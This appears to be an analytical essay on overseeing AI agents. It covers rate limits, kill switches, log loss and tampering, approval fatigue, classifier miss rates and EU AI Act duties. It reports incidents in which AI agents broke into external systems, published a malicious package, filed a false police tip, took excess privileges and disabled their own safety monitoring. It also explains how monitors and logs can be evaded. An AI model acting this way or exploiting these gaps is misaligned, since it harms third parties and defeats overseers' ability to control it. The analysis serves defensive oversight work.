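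The company can also reduce *r*. With a limit of two calls a minute, the agent completes 60 calls in the same half hour. A fixed budget helps even when nobody notices the problem, because an agent allowed 100 changes must stop there until a person renews the budget. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a framework for agents that manage a company's servers, recommends budgets for tool calls, changes and spending. Enforcing a budget requires a blocking hook, but that hook only has to count. The slow and difficult judgement can run asynchronously, without delaying the agent.

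### Harm from one act and harm that grows

A shorter delay reduces only the harm that is still to come. If the first act does harm *a*, and each further minute adds harm *b*, the total after *d* minutes is

*a* + *b* × *d*

When the agent emails the whole customer list at once, nearly all the harm is in *a*, and a response after one minute prevents little more harm than a response after a day. Suppose instead that the agent emails the outside address about one customer at a time, from a list of 5,000. At 12 emails a minute, a 30-minute delay exposes about 360 customers, or 7% of the list, and a one-minute delay exposes about 12.

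A company can sometimes turn harm that takes one call into harm that builds up over many. If its payment tool accepts any amount, an agent can empty the account in one call. If the tool refuses payments above $100, the agent needs many calls to do the same damage. At 12 calls a minute, it can spend at most $36,000 in 30 minutes. The agent can still misuse the tool, but a monitor that acts late can save some of the money.

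Both kinds of harm occurred in a group of incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude models were working on cybersecurity exercises that their instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Fortune (2026) reported that one model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. Each scan was a separate act, so stopping the model partway would have spared the remaining targets.

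Another model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main website for downloading Python software. The harm from this single act grew as other people's systems installed the package, 15 of them in the hour or so it was available. If the installations came at an even rate, removing the package after 20 minutes would have limited them to five. Halting the model would not have removed the package, but it could have prevented the next step, in which the model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. A response to this kind of act has to deal with both the agent and whatever it has left behind.

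Anthropic reported in a fuller assessment in September that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A monitor running half an hour late could therefore have stopped most of this activity, provided it recognised the first attack. Anthropic had no such monitor on these runs and found the incidents by searching old transcripts after the runs had ended.

### Stopping an agent by taking away its access

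A kill signal ends one process, which may not be enough to stop an agent. Many companies run their programs with Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines and usually starts a replacement when one of them stops. Podala Narasimha's framework is for agents in this setting. It includes a kill switch, a single action that the company should rehearse in advance and that does four things:

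- It revokes the agent's identity, meaning the credentials by which other services recognise it.
- It sets the number of running copies to zero, so that Kubernetes does not start another.
- It applies a network rule that cuts the agent off.
- It ends the agent's sessions with the gateway, a server that checks the agent's tool calls and passes them on.

Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity and ending the sessions would stop the agent even if its program kept running, because the agent can reach its tool servers only through the gateway. Those servers hold the passwords for the tools, so the agent never has them. The agent's only other outside connection is to its model.

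The argument depends on how developers set up the agent's access long before the emergency. If a developer once gave the agent a password for the mail server, revoking the agent's own identity leaves that password valid. The kill switch therefore needs the same complete coverage that Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is unclear how quickly the switch works on a busy system.

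The agent may also keep some access after the company decides to revoke it. Many services accept a temporary credential until it expires, without checking whether the agent's access has been revoked. If such a credential lasts 15 minutes and the agent can still reach the service directly, it could make another 180 calls at 12 a minute. The framework recommends short-lived credentials, which shorten this delay, and the network rule can cut off access before the credential expires. Neither measure stops work that the agent has already handed to others, such as a job it scheduled for midnight or an order it placed with a supplier. To deal with that work, the company needs a record of what the agent started.

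The framework raises alarms based on several records. One is Kubernetes' request log, where it flags new types of request and rates that are unusual compared with the agent's past behaviour. Another is the gateway's log of refused calls. A sudden run of refusals suggests that something the agent has read is steering it, so the slower monitor can use calls that a blocking hook has already stopped as a warning sign.

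For some faults, the evidence exists only after the action. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a failing program when the fault is in a database the program depends on. A restart is a normal repair, so a monitor judging the first one in advance would reasonably approve it, and only the result shows that it didn't help. Podala Narasimha's framework therefore uses a circuit breaker, a rule that suspends the agent and passes the problem to a person. The breaker trips after repeated failed repairs of the same thing, after repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve the reading that prompted it. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they can happen without an attacker.

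### Events that never reach the record

All these responses rely on a record of what the agent did, and the record may have gaps. A kernel hook usually writes its events to a buffer, a fixed area of memory that the monitor reads from. If events arrive faster than the monitor reads them, the buffer fills, and the system must either discard events or make the program wait.

Suppose the buffer has room for 100,000 events. The agent starts a large software build that produces 50,000 events a second, and the monitor can read 30,000. The buffer gains 20,000 events a second and is full after five seconds. From then on, the system loses 20,000 of every 50,000 events, or 40%. In general, a buffer of *B* events that receives *p* a second and passes on *q* fills in

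*B* / (*p* − *q*) seconds

and then loses a share of 1 − *q*/*p*. Doubling the buffer in the example would delay the losses by five seconds without making them any smaller, so a larger buffer helps only with short bursts.

Events can be lost without an attacker, and the gaps fall when the agent was busiest, which is when an investigator would least want them. Depending on its design, a full buffer may reject new events, so the record lacks the end of a burst of activity, or overwrite the oldest ones, so the record lacks the beginning.

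The simplest remedy is to put fewer events into the buffer. AgentSight, for example, discards events from unrelated programs while those events are still in the kernel. A monitor can also number the events. This doesn't recover lost ones, but a jump from 7,000 to 9,000 shows that those in between are missing. If the record has no gaps, the absence of an email is good evidence that the agent sent none through the monitored route. If there are gaps, the absence means much less, and it is misleading when the record doesn't show them.

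The last remedy is to block any action that the system cannot record. Administrators can set Linux's built-in audit system to carry on silently, write a warning, or stop the whole machine when its queue overflows. Few companies would stop a web server over a missing log entry. When Argus's buffer is full, it blocks only the operations that need approval.

### Records that the watched program can change

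An agent can accidentally destroy the evidence of its own actions. If a user asks it to free disk space and the monitor keeps its log on the same disk, the agent may delete the log as just another large old file. The company can prevent this particular accident by running the monitor under a separate user account whose files the agent cannot change.

Separate accounts do not protect the record once an intruder, or an agent following an intruder's instructions, has administrator access to the machine. Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) note that attackers regularly tamper with system logs after a break-in to hide their activity. Against an intruder with that access, the record has to reach a place where the machine's administrator cannot alter it, such as another machine, before the intruder can change it.

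Sending each entry to safe storage before letting the program continue would slow the machine too much. Ordinary audit systems therefore collect entries and send them in batches, often tens of seconds later. Until a batch is sent, an intruder can still edit it. On a busy server, the unsent entries may cover hundreds of thousands of system calls, quite possibly including those that show how the intruder got in.

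HardLog (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) shortens this period without making every event wait. It sends its log to a separate device that accepts new entries but does not let the monitored machine change old ones. When a program attempts one of the rare events that matter most for security, it has to wait until the device has stored the log. All other events go ahead immediately, and HardLog guarantees that their entries reach the device within a fixed time, which was 15 milliseconds in the prototype. A varied set of real programs ran 6.3% slower on average with the prototype.

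If a program makes 100,000 system calls a second, sending log entries in batches every 30 seconds exposes up to 3 million of them to tampering. HardLog's limit reduces that to about 1,500, and to none when a critical event occurs.

HardLog delays a critical event until it has written the log entry, whereas Elastic's collector lets a command go ahead first. HardLog doesn't judge events and cannot refuse them. It also protects only entries that already exist. An intruder who takes over the kernel can stop it from making new entries or feed it false ones. Entries written before the takeover survive, and those are usually what an investigator needs most.

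Protected storage can be inexpensive. *The Reverse File System* (2025) describes Socarrat, a device built from a small single-board computer, a memory card and an external disk for about €100. To the monitored machine it looks like an ordinary USB disk, but anything written to it stays there.

Other systems are designed to reveal an intruder's changes to the log rather than prevent them. In one common technique, the logging program uses a secret key to compute a short code for each entry, then derives a new key from the old one and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives later finds only the current key, which can't be used to forge codes for earlier entries. The intruder could still cut off the end of the log, so somebody has to keep a count of the entries elsewhere. Paccagnella and colleagues built CUSTOS to detect tampering in the large logs that operating systems produce. A company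 that detects tampering learns that it can't trust the log, but it doesn't get the missing entries back.

An AI agent also writes part of its own record, because a transcript contains the model's reasoning as well as its actions. A monitor that reads both may accept the model's account of what it was doing. Anthropic tested several monitors on the July incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. A set of offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the run, missed the upload to PyPI because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. These monitors had the complete transcript and no deadline, so reviewing a run later does not guarantee better judgement. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in these incidents. A monitor can rely less on the model's account by giving more weight to evidence the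 model did not write, such as the network addresses it reached.

### Delay in finding an incident and delay in reporting it

When companies have found harmful actions by searching old records, the delays have been far longer than 30 minutes. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, where it later found a fourth incident from January. That evidence had existed for about seven months before anyone looked at it.

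Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million (about 2%), and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions described in the July report before Anthropic told them, so the break-ins might have remained unknown without the transcripts.

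Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. In one case, a test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

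The spam filter limited the harm here, not Anthropic's monitoring. An early warning might have worked almost as well, because a false tip does damage only once somebody acts on it. If Anthropic had called the police within the hour, the police could have discarded the tip before any detective saw it. If the filter had let the tip through, a warning after 81 days would have been much less useful.

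Those 81 days include a delay in discovering the tip and a delay in reporting it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, based on press coverage, that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. That leaves less than three weeks between the discovery and the call to the police. In an incident at OpenAI the same summer, the company's delay in reporting was a larger part of the total.

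OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

| Step | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
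|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| The AI company finds out | More than two months later | By 12 August |
| The AI company notifies the agency | 7 October | 10 September |
| The agency learns of it | 7 October | 11 September |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. After a different incident in July, it began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and it found the breach during that review. The records already existed, so delivering them probably didn't cause the delay. Judging them took weeks because nobody had looked for this kind of behaviour.

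Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives another explanation for the 29 days. It reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

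The government added delays of its own. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

The agent had finished its work on the portal long before OpenAI discovered it, so faster reporting would not have reduced what the agent did. But anyone else who found the flaw could still have used it, and for at least 29 days OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not. Staff were working on repairs within three days of reading the email. A better monitor would have helped OpenAI discover the agent's work sooner. To shorten the delay in telling Services Australia, OpenAI needed only a rule that it notify a system's owner as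 soon as it has credible evidence of a break-in.

The email also shows why a complete record matters to the victim. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file, and that its review found "no evidence" of access to patient records. Services Australia could use the account of what the model did to guide its repairs. But how much it could trust the finding about patient records depended on whether OpenAI's record covered everything the agent had done.

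Both of Anthropic's reports led to controls that act earlier. After the break-ins, the company deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that after the October cases, Anthropic cut off all live web access for its internal evaluations. A model in such a test can still write a false tip, but it has no connection to send it through.

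## AI control that assumes intervention comes before harm

The classifier that Anthropic deployed after the July incidents blocks a tool call before it runs. Some published plans for supervising untrusted AI models also assume that a monitor can hold a suspicious action before it takes effect. That assumption is safe only under six conditions:

1. Every relevant action reaches the hook.
2. The action waits there for an answer.
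3. The action that runs is the one the monitor checked.
4. The monitor judges well enough in the time it has.
5. If the monitor crashes or doesn't answer, the system refuses the action.
6. The agent cannot change the hook or switch it off.

All six must hold for the same action. If the hook receives 90% of dangerous actions and the monitor recognises 90% of those, the company stops 81%. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 90%, because the other 10% never reach it.

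Engineers know how to meet most of these conditions, at least on the company's own machines. Waiting and failing closed are largely settings in the agent software, and copies, locks or a trusted helper process can prevent many race conditions. Protecting the hook from the agent has become more urgent. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported two incidents in October in which agents weakened internal safety monitoring while doing routine work. The separate account that protects a monitor's log can also protect the hook's code and settings.

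No setting can guarantee good judgement, though, whether the monitor is a person or a model.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Developers often leave the final decision to a person. Claude Code originally asked the user before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

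A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests they read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once per session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which replaces the user with a classifier,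 blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

It might seem best to use both reviewers. The published totals are enough to work out how often they agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
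| The person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure is based on only six commands, but the difference suggests that the two reviewers tend to miss the same commands, so a second reviewer may add less than its own success rate implies.

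These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change when it published the results. There was a difference in the same direction among real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

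Many users also stop permission requests from appearing, and even an attentive user can't refuse an action that Claude Code doesn't ask about. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### What auto mode checks before an action

Auto mode doesn't send every action to its classifier. Tools that only read or search skip the check, as do actions that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as one allowing a code formatter. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project all have to wait for the classifier. In the project folder example, the classifier would check the command to delete the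 old file and the email to the contractor, but not the use of the ordinary file tool to read the customer list.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user authorised.

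| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on the type of action. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the study with testers. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research.

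In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted too little evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the request to tidy the folder might or might not cover deleting the old file. A monitor can correctly identify what a command does and still be wrong about what the user wanted.

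The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision, and hostile text on a web page never reaches the classifier. But the classifier also has less information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

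Even a low rate of false alarms can produce more mistaken blocks than correct ones. Suppose 100,000 actions reach the classifier and 100 of them are dangerous. At the rates above, it stops 83 dangerous actions, misses 17 and blocks about 400 harmless ones, so about five of every six blocks are mistakes. This is tolerable in auto mode because a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry.

Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower for repeated requests, since the classifier is likely to classify similar commands similarly. Auto mode limits the risk by handing over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process.

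### Blocking every consequential action

Some security practitioners want every consequential action to pass a check before it runs. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by an employee of Zenity, which sells this kind of protection, argues for fixed rules in hooks. Fatigue doesn't affect a rule, so it produces the same result for the hundredth request as for the first. Security staff and auditors can read it without understanding the agent's code, and a company can apply the same rule to agents from several suppliers.

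Resilient Cyber cites a test of a system called PCAS, which checks each action against written rules. Agents complied with the rules in 48% of runs without PCAS and 93% with it. No run with PCAS broke a rule, so the other 7% presumably failed for some other reason, such as an unfinished task.

The newsletter's objection to using an AI classifier for this job is that nobody can fully verify its answers in advance, and verifiability was one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The objection is fair when a fixed rule is enough, since a program can check whether a payment exceeds $100 better than a model can. But a fixed rule can't determine whether "tidy the folder" permits deleting a particular file, so a company that allows only fixed rules has to forbid such deletions, allow them all, or ask a person.

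The approach works best when somebody has written down the agent's task precisely, which people rarely do for office tasks. For agents that test a client's security, OpenAI tells developers to compare each sensitive call with the agreed scope, including the target, the identity the agent is using and the dates of the test. The system should refuse anything outside that scope, and a person should decide unclear cases.

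If a person has to make most of the decisions, the delay adds up. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests would take 100 minutes, and the experiment suggests that the later requests would get very little attention. Resilient Cyber also acknowledges that hooks are only one layer of defence. A company can leave gaps in its rules, and an agent can reach a forbidden result through steps that are each permitted.

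### Reviewing most actions later

Another approach is to let the agent carry out most actions immediately, review them afterwards, and hold only those the company can't undo. Auto mode does this when it lets edits inside the project skip the classifier. OpenAI's broader version of late review checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes how the monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop the conversation.

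Late review suits work that is easy to reverse. The agent doesn't have to wait, and the monitor can look at a whole sequence of actions and its outcome. People also have fewer requests to review, which should help, but the experiment gives little reason to think this will be enough, since even testers early in a session missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. A company would probably also have to make its requests clearer, for example by showing the reviewer which files a command will delete.

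OpenAI warns that an action may finish before its monitor flags it, and that stopping the conversation "does not undo earlier actions". It therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The monitor can automatically stop only conversations it can follow from one request to the next. For some other requests it can only send an alert, and it doesn't cover requests made through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface.

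When OpenAI sends an alert that it has paused a request, it has registered a block, but the agent may still be running. The developer's own software runs the tools, so that software has to stop sending further actions and check what has already happened.

False alarms disrupt more work here than in auto mode, because OpenAI provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, as auto mode does, and every flag ends the task. If the errors are independent, about a third of all 100-step tasks would end by mistake. A late monitor that stops the agent therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a blocking monitor that allows a retry, and it may have to ignore more doubtful cases to achieve this.

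Reviewing an action later means the agent doesn't have to wait, but the review still takes computing power. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its additional monitoring to require about 20% more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a cost of developing models and says OpenAI does not plan to pass it directly to customers. A company that runs its own monitor will have to pay for the computing power whether or not the agent waits.

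The company also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. The Atomix test showed how much harm one wrong label can cause, and disclosures are easy to mislabel.

### Relying first on narrow permissions

A company can also limit what the agent can do, so that less depends on anyone's judgement. If the mail tool delivers only to addresses inside the company, the agent can't use it to send the customer list to the contractor. This holds whether the agent misunderstood the task, tried too hard to help, followed a hostile note or pursued a goal of its own. The tool doesn't have to detect which of these happened, and the limit stays the same however long the session lasts.

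Janus is based on the premise that intervention comes before harm, and current developers still accept much of it. In its guidance for security testing, OpenAI tells developers to enforce limits on files, networks and identities separately from the reviewer, so the limits still apply if the reviewer approves something it should have refused.

An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. A second limit, denying the agent's own identity permission to grant that role, would have stopped the attempt even if the classifier had missed it.

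The main objection is the work involved. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. Narrow permissions also block legitimate work, such as sending an invoice to a contractor when the agent isn't allowed to email outsiders.

People who find limits inconvenient tend to loosen them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost anything in practice. Anthropic now ignores such broad rules in auto mode, so those commands go to the classifier. Companies therefore have a reason to let an administrator set the most important limits, and to make those limits easy enough to work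 with that employees don't keep asking for exceptions.

The three approaches are more compatible than their advocates sometimes suggest, and OpenAI's guidance for security testing combines the first and last. It makes sense to restrict permissions first, because no monitor has to judge actions the agent cannot take. Fixed rules can then decide the clear cases among the irreversible actions it can still take, and a model or a person can decide the rest. Review after the action is enough for changes the company can undo.

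The hardest decisions still remain after all this, such as whether an agent that needs to change a live system should make a particular change. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the results of its own experiment. The advice and the results may be consistent, because the experiment tested people who met one dangerous command among many routine requests, and an engineer examining a single important change may do much better. The experiment didn't measure that kind of review, so a company that depends on it should test it, for example by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request.

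### Logs and human intervention in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats recording and intervention as separate duties. Both apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and would not normally cover an agent that organizes files in a project folder.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. An asynchronous hook could meet these requirements, because the article doesn't require an action to wait for its log entry.

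The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee an AI system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar means that halts it in a safe state. A hook that only writes a log doesn't give anyone these powers.

However, Article 14 doesn't generally require the system to wait for approval before each action. Suppose an agent screens applicants and emails the rejections itself. A manager with a stop button could halt it after the first wrongful rejection and reverse that decision by writing to the applicant. Whether this is enough depends on the system's risks and autonomy, because the article requires stronger oversight where these are greater. Oversight of an irreversible action seems unlikely to be effective without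 a check beforehand.

The article does require a check beforehand in one case. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 also requires the logs of such systems to identify the people who verified the results, which helps show whether the check was done.

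Neither duty applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the current dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 12 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as safety parts of lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

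Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The experiment with testers suggests that this may be difficult in practice. A log could show that a person approved every action without showing that they had stopped reading the requests. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because they don't capture how people exercised their oversight. Recording what the reviewer saw, how long each request was open and how often the reviewer refused one would capture some of this.

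Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign competent people to oversee them and must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months may be too short for late review. Anthropic took longer than that to find its January incident, and a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the evidence by then.
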